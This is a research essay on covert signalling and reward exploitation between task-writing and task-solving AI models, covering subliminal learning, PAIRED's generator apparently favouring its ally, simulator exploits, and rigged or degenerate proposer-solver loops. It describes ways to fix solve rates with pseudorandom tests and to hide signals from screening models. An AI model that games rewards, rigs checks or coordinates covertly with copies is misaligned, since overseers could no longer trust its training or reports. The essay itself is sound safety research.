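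Other accounts concern the pace of learning. Demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a small bias in each sample that slowly adds up in the student, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student as estimating the teacher's vector from very noisy evidence.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on of limited complexity. Transfer peaked at middling complexity and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, so LoRA is not required. Transfer also depends heavily on the prompt. The wolf-loving student's preference fell from 50.4% with its training prompt to 12.9% without it. A generator and trainee normally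 work under different prompts, which would weaken transfer between them.

### Related traits and unknown traits

In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (October 2026), Zhao and Zhong tested what else changes in the student besides the teacher's trait. They gave each teacher a preference for one of 30 colours, cities or animals, then measured how much more likely the student became to give each of the 30 as an answer. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's own trait still came first roughly seven times as often as the 3% or so expected if the gains were random.

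Related traits tended to rise together, which counts against one part of Hadley and Gultepe's account, that a teacher that loves lions need not produce numbers similar to those of a teacher that loves tigers. Across twelve settings, the similarity between two teachers' number choices correlated with the transfer between their traits at 0.28 to 0.72. The effect of adding the teacher's vector to the student correlated with transfer at 0.35 to 0.81, while correlations for measures based on entangled tokens were mostly near zero. These results support the steering-vector account, at least in the Qwen model used for this comparison.

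Egan and colleagues worked on finding a trait that nobody has named. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher produce data for several unrelated tasks and trains a separate copy of the student on each. The trait should change every copy in about the same way, while the skills differ from task to task. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in weights and $S$ is the matrix that records how the changes vary across tasks, the estimated direction of the trait is

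$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}.$$

Suppose four tasks change the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 in the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change is mostly in the skill direction. The variances are 0.01 and 16. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.375 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely in the trait direction.

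They computed the direction from nine tasks and tested it on a tenth. Subtracting it from the tenth student removed the animal preference with little loss of performance. Exaggerating it made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an investigator could identify the trait. They tested only one model and only animal preferences, and used the same instruction across tasks. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret it.

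STIFLE would probably miss a colour code because it would tend to class the code as a skill. The method assumes that the trait is useless for the tasks and looks the same in all of them, but a code is useful and might differ between environments.

### Why a trait is not a code

Subliminal learning doesn't require the teacher and student to share a code, and nobody rewards the teacher for transmitting anything. It changes the student's traits, and the change shows up even in conversations that contain no numbers. A covert signal instead gives the trainee information about one environment, and a trainee that already knows the code can use that information without any further change to its weights.

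In the ten-door level, a trainee that had picked up its generator's preference for owls would still find the prize only 10% of the time, because the preference stays the same while the prize moves from level to level. The teacher's numbers also don't meet the definition of a signal, since nothing shaped the teacher to choose them for their effect on the student, so they are closer to a cue.

Subliminal learning might still help a code spread. If training had led a generator to associate red with door three, a trainee that started from the same model might pick up the association by imitating the generator's text, even if that text never mentioned colours. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a trait transfers.

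### When the trainee learns from reward

Most trainees in generated environments learn from rewards for their own actions rather than by imitating the generator's text. The gradient-step argument assumes a student trained to match its teacher's outputs, so it doesn't apply directly to them.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested an intermediate case called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher only supplies the probability it assigns to each word or word fragment in them. The student, a Llama model, initially gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions, while its teachers did so for 83.3%. On-policy distillation on harmless prompts raised the student's rate to 67.2%, compared with 57.6% for imitating the teacher's filtered text. Removing the student's own misaligned answers before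 each update made no difference. The rate reached only 24.5% when the prompts were maths problems, so the effect depended heavily on the choice of prompts.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested training with one reward per attempt, which is much less detailed feedback than a score for every word. A small model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, eight lists at a time. The judge was the same model with an added preference, such as a liking for elephants. It gave each list a single score based on how likely the judge itself would have been to write that list. Ordinary reinforcement learning then favoured the lists that scored above the others in their group. An identical student trained under a judge that preferred tigers, and the difference between the two students measured the transfer.

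To a first approximation, one update changes the student's preference $B$ by

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i k_i$$

where $A_i$ is list $i$'s score relative to its group, and $k_i$ measures how much more likely the student would be to write that list if its preference for elephants grew slightly. The judge's trait gets through only if it raises the scores of lists with a high $k_i$. Two models with the same weights are more likely to have matching quirks of this kind.

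Transfer appeared in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, material and animals. The effects were small, typically changing the relative odds of the two animal names by about 7%. The animals that students actually named shifted in only two of the twelve combinations tested, and chance could explain that. The causal evidence is stronger, because the transfer disappeared in both combinations Kim and Choi tried when they gave both twins the average of the two judges' scores. They did not establish transfer with larger judges or judges from another model family. Tang and colleagues, using word-by-word feedback, found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, so close ancestry may matter more when the feedback is less detailed.

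In environment design, whether the generator can pass its traits to the trainee depends largely on who does the scoring. In the ten-door level, the reward depends only on finding the prize, so the generator's traits cannot affect how one attempt scores against another. A generator that writes its own scoring program, as SPADE's does, could bias the scores toward its own preferences, and so could a model that judges free-form answers. The generator also chooses which tasks the trainee practises, but nobody seems to have tested whether that choice alone can pass on an unrelated trait.

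If the generator and trainee share one set of weights, the trainee already has every trait in those weights. Subliminal learning could then pass on only preferences that come from the generator's prompt.

### Can copies coordinate without agreeing first?

People who have to meet in a city without having arranged a place often choose the same landmark. Copies of a model might likewise choose the same code without arranging it. Shirnin and Kudelya tested this with a word game in which one copy hints to a second which of two words is the target. They used each pair of words twice, with the target swapped, and counted a success only if the second copy was right both times, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

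When the first copy had to avoid obvious signals, and a screening model failed any description that contained one, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 91.7% of pairs. One illustrative strategy is to make the first letters of a description spell TARGET. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 64% of pairs, three other models on between 36% and 39%, and the remaining two scored below chance. One of those two often ran out of space while working out how to hide its signal.

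Shirnin and Kudelya also tested pairs of different models on a smaller set of words, chosen because each model had already succeeded on them with its own copy. The mixed pairs succeeded on 40% to 83% of these words. This is one argument for using unrelated models for the two roles, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit because choosing the words this way guaranteed a same-model score of 100%.

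Shirnin and Kudelya saw no successful coordination in a few informal trials where the second copy did not know it was playing a signalling game. A trainee would not know either, but finding a message would increase its reward, and it would have thousands of attempts.

Shared associations could therefore matter most at the start of learning. In the two-door game, if the two networks are unrelated, the initial link between prize and paint ($x$) may conflict with the one between paint and choice ($y$). These links would probably agree if both networks were copies of a model that associates red with left.

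Sharing weights during training could speed up the next stage, because strengthening the association in one role may strengthen it in the other. If half of each change carried over, the updates would become

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + 0.1(y_n + 0.5x_n), \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + 0.1(x_n + 0.5y_n)$$

and $x + y$ would grow by 15% per update instead of 10%. From the same starting point as before, both links would reach about 0.1 after 17 updates instead of 24. The figure of one half is only an illustration. Given how much subliminal learning depends on matching prompts, the real carry-over between a prompt for writing levels and a prompt for playing them might be much smaller.

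## Has a learned generator ever been caught favouring a partner?

This has apparently happened once, in the PAIRED project. The generator seems to have made the task easier for its ally, the antagonist, and harder for the protagonist, the agent PAIRED is meant to train. The account appeared six years after the method, in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about AI systems that surprised their developers. Dharna, Lu and colleagues had asked researchers for surprising stories, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is. They thank Natasha Jaques, one of PAIRED's two lead authors, among the people who sent in stories, so this one probably came from the project itself. But it is a paraphrase and contains no measurements.

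### The PAIRED experiment

In a PAIRED experiment, researchers trained agents to control a simulated robot, and the generator could change the resistance of the robot's joints during an episode. Training failed. The generator appeared to tell the two agents apart, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist. This unequal treatment directly raised the generator's reward, which was the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's.

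Dharna and colleagues never fully worked out the mechanism. They suggest that once the two agents began visiting different states, the generator could infer from the current state which agent it was facing, and then push harder in states typical of the protagonist. They add that the antagonist might have learned to return to states the generator could recognise, much like the handshakes in Hanabi. In their summary, they state more definitely that the generator set trivial tasks for the antagonist and impossible ones for the protagonist, but the observations they report don't fully support this.

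A generator could favour the antagonist without identifying either agent, by exploiting a posture that is more common in one than in the other. Suppose two robots walk equally well, and each earns 1 point for a step without a push and 0 for a step with one. Because they started from different random weights, the protagonist leans forward in 80% of its steps and the antagonist in 20%. A generator that always pushes, or never does, gets a reward of 0. If it pushes only when a robot leans forward, the antagonist averages 0.8 and the protagonist 0.2, and the generator gets the difference, 0.6. If the antagonist then leaned forward in only 5% of its steps, its own score would rise to 0.95 and the generator's reward to 0.75.

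Regret is supposed to compare two agents in the same level. In PAIRED's formal description, a level is a sequence of settings $\theta$ that the generator chooses without seeing what the agent does in that episode. A generator that reacts to the robot falls outside that description, because the two agents then get different sequences, $\theta^A$ and $\theta^P$. The generator's reward splits into two parts:

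$$U^{\theta^A}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta^P}(\pi^P) = \left[U^{\theta^P}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta^P}(\pi^P)\right] + \left[U^{\theta^A}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta^P}(\pi^A)\right]$$

The first bracket compares the agents under the forces that the protagonist experienced, which is what regret was meant to measure. The second measures what the antagonist gains from facing its own forces instead. In the example, replaying the protagonist's recorded pushes on the antagonist would hit 80% of its steps whatever its posture, so it would score only 0.2. The first bracket is therefore 0 and the second is 0.6, so the whole reward comes from favouritism. The same replay would have separated skill from favouritism in the real experiment, but Dharna and colleagues don't report one.

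The two agents still face the same rule, "push if the robot leans forward", and ordinary training should teach the protagonist to avoid the pushes by standing up straight. It is unclear why this didn't happen with the real protagonist. Perhaps the forces were so strong that it had too few successes to learn from.

### What the 2020 paper contains

The original PAIRED paper and its appendices do not mention the failure. They do report success in a similar experiment, the one with the hopping robot, where PAIRED's agents coped better than minimax agents with changes in mass and friction. In that experiment, however, the generator's only input was the time step and both agents were subject to the same forces, so $\theta^A$ and $\theta^P$ in the equation above were identical and the second bracket was always 0.

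These restrictions may have been a fix, but Dennis and colleagues don't explain why they chose them, and the 2026 account doesn't date the failed experiment. It may have been an early version of the hopping-robot experiment or a separate one. The maze experiments were safe from this kind of favouritism because the generator finished building before either agent moved.

### A similar gap without favouritism

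A lasting gap between the two agents is weak evidence of favouritism, because PAIRED can produce one even when both agents face identical levels. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues found this in a car-racing game where the generator set 12 points to define a track and both agents then drove it.

The protagonist never recovered from early tracks that exposed its weaknesses. After about 2 million training steps, the tracks became much simpler, but the protagonist kept failing while the antagonist kept doing well. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. Easy tracks already produced a large difference between their scores, so the generator had no incentive to build harder ones.

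Mediratta and colleagues treat this as a failure of learning. Giving the generator and both agents a bonus for unpredictable behaviour was enough to prevent it. This supports their interpretation, because an agent that has stopped exploring can be explained without a private arrangement.

The unequal forces are the one piece of evidence that the robot experiment has and the car-racing one lacks, but they may not mean that the generator recognised a particular agent. If it had learned to push any robot that was about to fall, it would have pushed the weaker agent more often because that agent wobbled more.

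### Which way the information went

If the conjecture is right, the information that mattered went from the agents to the generator, whereas in the ten-door level it goes from the generator to the agents. The robot's posture was a cue. It would have become a signal only if the antagonist had learned to adopt a recognisable posture because this brought easier treatment. Dharna and colleagues suggest that only as a possibility.

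The generator's help did not require a message, because changing a joint's resistance changes the task itself. It works even on an agent that has learned nothing about the generator. In the biologists' terms, this is coercion rather than signalling. An agent can detect small forces, so a generator could in principle use them as a code, but nothing in the account suggests that this one did.

I expect a generator to learn this kind of favouritism much more easily than a colour code. Pushing one agent harder affects the generator's reward in the same episode, whereas a code has no effect until a receiver learns to respond to it. The PAIRED case is therefore weak evidence about whether a generator could learn a colour code.

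### A puzzle writer and its labeller

In the second case, the message was in text that has no effect on how the task works, but the receiver was a judge rather than a trainee. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) presents ACES, a system that generates Python puzzles meant to be hard, solvable and varied. ACES measures variety by which of 20 programming skills, such as recursion or hashing, each puzzle requires.

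1. The program picks a target combination of skills at random.
2. It finds the three nearest combinations that already have puzzles, and takes one puzzle from each as an example.
3. A language model writes new puzzles for the target combination.
4. A solver attempts each puzzle 50 times, and the program discards any puzzle that the solver never solves.
5. A labelling model decides which skills the puzzle needs, and the puzzle joins the archive under those labels.

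In preliminary experiments, the writing model produced simple, generic puzzles whose descriptions listed the target skills, whether or not the puzzles needed them. The labelling model assigned the listed skills as labels, so simple puzzles entered the archive under rare combinations of skills. The program then used these puzzles as examples unusually often, so the writing model copied their misleading descriptions in later puzzles.

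The sampling rule explains why the problem spread. Even the finished runs filled only about 700 of the roughly 21,700 possible combinations, so most targets had no puzzles. A mislabelled puzzle in a sparse region would be among the nearest examples for many targets.

Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by separating the two jobs. A model now writes the description from the finished puzzle and its solution, with no mention of the target skills, and the labelling model reads that description. In Dharna and colleagues' slightly different account, the false claims were comments at the top of the code, the problem arose in a test that began with only three puzzles, and the repaired labeller saw only the code. In both accounts, the labeller had relied on the writer's claims.

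After the fix, the researchers labelled 60 puzzles by hand. About 71% of the model's labels matched theirs, and the model found 75% of the labels they had assigned. ACES also produced more varied puzzles than the older methods on measures its search had not used, so most of the variety was probably real. Neither account gives the number of mislabelled puzzles in the early runs.

"Deception" may be too strong a word for what the writer did. Its prompt named the target skills, so a model that failed to build them into the puzzle could still have repeated them in the description. Training didn't reward it for misleading anyone either, because the published experiments used one model with frozen weights, Llama 3 70B, for every role. Only the archive changed, and it favoured descriptions that the labeller accepted. The labeller never adapted, and the message was in plain English, so there was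 no private convention.

### An agent that exploited its simulator

In the third case, only the trainee adapted. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a neural network on 10,000 episodes of random play to imitate part of the video game Doom, then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent has to dodge fireballs, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100.

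In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could sometimes make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent's input included the simulator's internal memory, which made flaws in the simulation easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator harder to exploit by adding randomness to its predictions. With very little randomness, agents scored 2,086 on average in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, less than the 210 scored by an agent that moved at random. With the best setting they tried, agents scored 918 in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game. The first result was partly due to the simulator itself, because at that setting the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so the agent couldn't learn to dodge fireballs.

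The flaws were cues, because the simulator had learned to predict the game, finished training before the agent started, and gained nothing when the agent scored well. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between training the agent and retraining the simulator on the agent's play in the real game. The simulator could then adapt to the agent, but it would still be trained for accuracy, so data showing that real fireballs don't vanish should gradually correct the error. A simulator rewarded when the agent scored well would instead have an incentive to keep the error.

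### Who adapted to whom

| Case | What adapted | What stayed fixed | What a case of covert signalling would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED with reactive forces | The generator and both agents, to one another | Nothing | A message from the generator that its partner had learned to read |
| ACES | The archive of examples, to the labelling model | The weights of every model | A receiver that learned, and a code that outsiders couldn't read |
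| The Doom simulator | The agent, to the simulator | The simulator | A sender shaped by the agent's response |

The PAIRED experiment is the only case in which both sides learned, but it is also reported in the least detail. The account omits what the generator could observe, how large the difference in forces was, and whether the pattern came back when training restarted from new random weights. Dennis and colleagues released their code, so a new experiment could let the generator see the robot's state, record the forces on each agent and replay them on the other, which would settle whether the generator favoured the antagonist. To find out whether the two had also developed a signalling code, researchers would have to give the generator useful information, such as which way the ground is about to slope, and a way to send it that doesn't make walking easier.

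## What goes wrong when one language model writes tasks and another solves them?

In the PAIRED project's failed robot experiment, the only thing the generator was reported to control was the resistance of the robot's joints. A generator that is a language model can write almost any text or program, so it has many more ways to pass on an answer, and more ways to raise its reward without passing on anything. Most reported failures seem to involve no message, but they can look much like a private code because the generator's reward goes up and the trainee learns little.

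### The proposer–solver loop

Much of this work builds on two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, use a version of the loop that follows Absolute Zero closely:

1. A prompt asks the generator for a task, here a short Python program and an input. The trainee will have to predict the program's output.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program twice. If it runs without errors and gives the same output both times, the task enters the training pool, with that output as the right answer.
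3. The trainee attempts the task several times.
4. A conventional program compares each attempt with the right answer.
5. The trainee earns 1 for each correct attempt. The generator earns more when fewer attempts succeed.
6. The training algorithm updates the model for both roles, and the loop begins again.

In Absolute Zero, one model plays both roles under different prompts. R-Zero determines the right answer differently, by majority vote, so the most common answer among the trainee's attempts counts as correct (Huang, Liu and colleagues, *G-Zero*, 2026).

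To tell whether a failure of this loop is a private code, it helps to imagine an outsider, an agent of similar ability that never trained with the generator. If something in the task reveals the answer to the trainee but not to the outsider, the generator and trainee have probably developed a code. If the outsider can use it equally well, it is an ordinary hint or cue. If the tasks reveal nothing about the answer to either agent and have stopped being useful, the failure is degeneration.

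### Fixing the solve rate without a message

In Wei and colleagues' bug-writing system, the generator scores highest when the trainee repairs a bug in roughly a quarter of its attempts. They explain in an appendix how a capable enough generator could achieve that rate whatever the trainee does.

The simplest method is a test that ignores the repair and passes at random with the desired probability. Developers might respond by requiring every test to give the same result each time. The generator could then write a test that calculates a pseudorandom result from the text of the repaired code. The same repair would always get the same result, but eight different repairs would still get a mixture of passes and failures. If the developers also require the original, bug-free code to pass, the generator can write the test to check for that code and pass it.

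Taking away the generator's control of the tests wouldn't be enough either. The generator could put the random failure into the software itself and hide it from the trainee by scrambling the whole codebase. The trainee could then only make things worse, so its best response would be to do nothing.

The equivalent in the ten-door level is a program that ignores which door the trainee opens and awards the prize in 26% of attempts. Under Wei and colleagues' reward, this would earn the generator 0.37 per level, slightly more than the 0.35 it could get from the best colour code. It would also work immediately, even if the trainee had learned nothing. This is degeneration, because an outsider would win exactly as often as the trainee. If a generator can rig the scoring, doing so is a faster and easier way to get the reward than developing a private code.

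Wei and colleagues present this as a theoretical possibility and don't report seeing it in training. They add that a generator with no awareness of its own situation might never find the strategy, however intelligent it was. Their system restores the original test files before scoring a repair, which blocks the simplest version. But the generator writes both the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results, and it could in principle add a random failure to either.

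### Turning one dial

A generator with less freedom can still settle on one narrow type of task and adjust its difficulty. Wei and colleagues call such a generator a "tunnel-vision" challenger and expect one could arise in Absolute Zero too. In their example, the generator sets long multiplication problems, lengthening the numbers until the trainee succeeds at the desired rate and again whenever the trainee improves.

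Joining several tasks and counting only complete success would have the same effect. If the trainee solves each part 80% of the time, it solves a chain of six 26% of the time. If it improves to 90%, it solves a chain of thirteen 25% of the time. The generator keeps getting nearly its maximum reward, while the trainee practises the same few things. This resembles the pacts that Blair and Pollack described in self-play, and it would be just as easy to notice.

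*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in very long training runs. The trainee had to prove 3,323 mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each theorem the trainee had not yet proved, the generator wrote a related one meant to be easier, and the trainee attempted both theorems eight times each. The generator's reward for a theorem it wrote was $1 - s$, where $s$ is the fraction of attempts that succeeded, but it was zero if no attempt succeeded or the theorem was among the easiest 30% in its batch.

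With only this reward, the generator's theorems gradually turned into long strings of claims joined by "or". The share of theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the original set, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. After about 4 million model outputs, the generator was producing many more theorems that the trainee could solve and learn from, but they didn't help the trainee prove more of the original theorems.

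To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, played by a frozen copy of the starting model. The Guide scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the program multiplied the generator's reward by that score. The share of "or" statements then stayed close to its original level. They estimate from the learning curves that the trainee would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This gain is small, since they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. When they removed the Guide and also stopped showing the generator the unproved theorems, the trainee did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning and no generator.

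The "or" statements are probably degeneration, since adding clauses is an easy way to adjust difficulty and a person can easily see the change. But such statements would also be unusually well suited to carrying a code. To prove "A or B or C", the trainee usually has to pick one claim and prove it, much as it has to pick a door in the corridor. If the generator tended to put the provable claim last, a trainee that noticed this would succeed more often without getting better at proofs. Nothing in the reported results suggests that this happened, though a code, like degeneration, would have produced many solved theorems that didn't help elsewhere.

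The Guide might not have caught a signal hidden in the order of a theorem's claims. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long test run and instructed the Guide to mark down the flaws they noticed. Such a signal in a short, tidy theorem would look normal.

### Drifting away from human language

Wei and colleagues argue that long self-play would pull a model away from ordinary human language, even if it first learned from human text. Of their warnings, this comes closest to describing a private code. Many languages would work for any one game, and many of those are more efficient than English because they only have to cover that game. They compare this to a closed software team whose three-letter acronyms outsiders can't understand.

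A task written in such a language would depend on a convention that outsiders don't know, but the convention might only shorten the task without giving away the answer. It also wouldn't be covert, because anyone could see that it wasn't normal English. A covert signal would need wording that still reads as normal English but has acquired a second meaning. Wei and colleagues' argument doesn't establish that training would produce such wording, because efficiency is a reason to shorten messages but not to disguise them.

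Wei and colleagues' system gives the two roles little opportunity to develop a language of their own, because the trainee gets no written description of the bug. The trainee's prompt instead shows the tests that the generator removed or weakened, and the trainee has to make them pass. The researchers chose this design partly because a program can't easily judge the quality of free text.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that play between a generator and a trainee eventually degenerated into "adversarial nonsense" in some runs. The generator wrote instructions, the trainee followed them, and a separate reward model scored the responses. The trainee's reward was the score, and the generator's was the negative of that score. When play degenerated, the trainee often answered most requests in Python, even when this was clearly unhelpful.

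The reward model gave high scores to Python, and the trainee exploited this flaw. This is a simpler explanation than a private language between the generator and the trainee. The generator had no incentive to help, because it lost when the trainee gained. The flaw was closer to a cue than a signal for the trainee, and it came from the scoring rather than the tasks.

Kuba and colleagues fixed the problem by having the original model rate the quality of each exchange on a seven-point scale and adding the rating to both roles' rewards. Training then stayed stable for as long as they ran it. But as they note, the game was no longer zero-sum. Both roles are now rewarded for anything that raises the original model's rating, so the fix brings back some of the shared interest that a covert code requires.

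### How much does the generator learn from the solve rate?

A covert code between the generator and the solver can form only if the generator learns which details of a task raise its reward. Wei and colleagues tested a version of their system in which the generator earned +1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, regardless of how many repair attempts succeeded. The resulting model did almost as well on real software problems as the model whose generator also learned from the solve rate.

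They suggest that the solve rate is too weak and noisy a signal. It is a single number, so the generator can't learn from it what made a bug hard. If the true rate is 26%, the rate measured over eight attempts typically misses it by about 16 percentage points. If a particular wording in a comment raised the true rate by two points, the generator would need about 480 bugs with that wording and 480 without it before the difference was twice its standard error, even if all the bugs were otherwise equally hard. The wording of a comment usually affects the solve rate far less than the size of the bug does. A generator that learns little about difficulty from this reward should therefore learn even less about an arbitrary code.

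This suggests that the pressure towards a code was weak in their system, but the experiment measured how well the finished model repaired software, not how the generator's bugs changed. The runs were also fairly short, at 150 training steps. Bailey and colleagues also measured solve rates over eight attempts, and their generator ended up writing in a completely different style, so such a noisy estimate can change what a generator writes over a long enough run. Long "or" statements may have been easier to discover than a code because they could change the difficulty without the trainee first learning a convention.

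Bailey and colleagues also found that the generator stops learning when the trainee's behaviour becomes too predictable. This happened quickly with one common training method. The trainee's eight attempts at a theorem nearly always all succeeded or all failed, and the generator received no reward in either case. A vague colour code would have the same problem, since it needs a trainee that keeps varying its guesses.

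### When agreement counts as success

Under majority voting, the trainee's reward doesn't depend on whether its answer is correct. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used this method for arithmetic and algebra, where checking an answer is about as hard as working it out. The trainee answers each question four times, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The generator earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 if all four are the same or all four are different.

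The trainee's accuracy on a separate set of multiplication problems rose from 79.1% to 94.8%, and on linear equations from 44% to 60%. For comparison, Chen and colleagues rewarded the trainee just for putting its answer in the right format, which raised accuracy to 82.6% and 55.3%. Formatting may therefore explain most of the gain on equations but little of the gain on multiplication. The task-writing model didn't write the test problems, so a private code between the two models can't explain either gain. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that if the model keeps converging on the same wrong answer, nothing in the system will correct it.

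A task might indicate which answer to agree on. Suppose the trainee makes four attempts at the same ten-door corridor, and nobody checks where the prize is. If it guesses at random, its attempts choose four different doors about half the time, and the generator earns 0.50 on average. The trainee earns an average of 0.38 per attempt if ties go to one of the tied doors. If the paint narrows the trainee's guesses to three doors, the generator's average rises to 0.96 and the trainee's to 0.59.

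Both sides gain even if the three doors don't include the prize, so the generator needs no information, which an ordinary code would require. But the trainee doesn't need a message from the generator either, because the simplest way to satisfy an agreement reward is to give the same answer every time. The trainee could always open door one, which would give it a reward of 1 and the generator 0.

A message from the generator would be more useful if the trainee couldn't give the same answer to every question, for example because training penalised it for straying too far from the original model. The trainee's attempts at a question would then need another way to match. They might always answer with the last number in the question. That habit would start as a cue, and would become a signal only if the generator began choosing the last number because of its effect on the answers. Under Chen and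 colleagues' reward, the generator would gain from doing so only as long as the answers didn't become unanimous.

### Taking away the filter

Pu and colleagues compared an agreement reward with a correctness reward. They also varied the filter in step 2 of the loop. With the filter off, the training pool accepted anything in the right format, including programs that crashed or gave different outputs on different runs. They also calculated the generator's reward in two ways, comparing the trainee's answers either with the program's true output or with the output the generator had claimed.

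They repeated the experiment in an invented language with 15 operations, in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python test and 53% on the invented-language test.

| Filter | Trainee earns reward for | Generator's reward uses | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct answers | True output | 71% | 61% |
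| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Correct answers | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Correct answers | Claimed output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7% | 18% |

Even a trainee that received no feedback on whether its answers were correct improved greatly with the filter on. Every Python run collapsed without the filter, though the causes varied.

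When the trainee's reward depended on correct answers, the generator filled the pool with programs that had no stable output, for example because the output depended on how the computer ordered a set. The generator earns more when the trainee fails, and nobody can reliably predict the output of such programs. In the invented language, which has no unstable programs, the model stayed near its starting score. This is degeneration, and the generator's reward rules out a covert code that would help the trainee.

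When the trainee's reward depended on agreement, its 16 attempts came to agree almost perfectly but were almost always wrong. This took about 200 training steps in Python. It also happened to a lesser degree in the invented language, so unstable programs can't be the whole explanation.

In one of the agreement runs, the generator and the trainee can both be rewarded for the same outcome. If the generator is rewarded more when answers differ from the true output, and the trainee is rewarded more when its answers match each other, both do best when every attempt gives the same wrong answer. A task that pointed to a particular wrong answer would increase both rewards. Pu and colleagues found that this version collapsed faster than the one in which the generator's reward used its own claimed output. They call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox" and attribute it to the generator's access to the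 true output, which they say leads it to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the trainee can most quickly learn to agree.

The shared incentive for wrong answers is another possible explanation, but I doubt it produced a code. The rewards were the same with the filter on, when the trainee reached 67%. The trainee could also agree on a wrong answer by ignoring the task. Accuracy and agreement scores alone can't show whether the shared answers depended on anything in the tasks, and the difference in speed seems to be based on one run of each version.

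Pu and colleagues also let through varying shares of the faulty programs. They call this share the "leak rate", which does not refer to leaked answers. At 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while the score on the Python test fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. The score was still 65.1% at 20%, but it was 0.4% at 40%. Even at 40%, a broader average over several kinds of test remained slightly above its starting value. A respectable average can therefore hide almost complete failure on the kind of task the generator writes.

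### Hints as part of the design

G-Zero, the system of Huang and colleagues, asks the generator for hints openly. It is meant for requests such as writing and advice, where no program can check the answer. (Their paper calls the trainee the "Generator" and the model that writes tasks the "Proposer".)

1. The generator writes a request and a short hint.
2. The trainee answers the request without seeing the hint.
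3. A program calculates how much less likely the trainee would have been to write that answer if it had seen the hint.
4. The generator's reward is this drop in likelihood, minus penalties for long hints and repetitive requests.
5. After the generator's training, the trainee answers new requests both with and without hints. Training then makes it favour the hinted kind of answer even when there is no hint.

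For a request $q$, a hint $h$ and an unassisted answer made up of $T$ words or word fragments $a_1, \ldots, a_T$, the drop is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right]$$

where $\pi$ gives the trainee's probabilities and $a_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the hint halved the probability of every word, $\delta$ would be about 0.69.

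This reward measures how much the hint changes the answer, whether or not the answer improves. A hint to answer in French would make an English answer far less likely, so the generator would earn a high reward even if French was no use to anyone. The reward is closer to the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues than to SPADE's, which depends on whether the trainee's return goes up.

The prompt includes an instruction not to give away the full answer in the hint, but the reward encourages doing so, because stating the answer is an effective way to change a wrong one. Huang and colleagues call this "answer leakage" and suspect it is more common among hints with a high $\delta$. They therefore train the trainee only on the half of the examples with the lowest $\delta$.

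They tested this filter on a model that scored 8.81% in maths before training. One round of training raised its score to 11.78% with the low half, 10.37% with the high half and 10.58% with all the examples. Its score for following instructions started at 52.78% and moved to 53.03%, 51.97% and 53.08% respectively. These results fit their suspicion, but the differences are small, and training on a middle band gave the best maths score, 12.54%. High-$\delta$ examples may also be worse because, as Huang and colleagues point out, answers far from what the trainee would normally write can make training unstable.

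The hints had a larger effect in the second round than in the first. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator had to write more sophisticated hints for a stronger trainee, but hints that gave away more of the answer could also produce the same increase.

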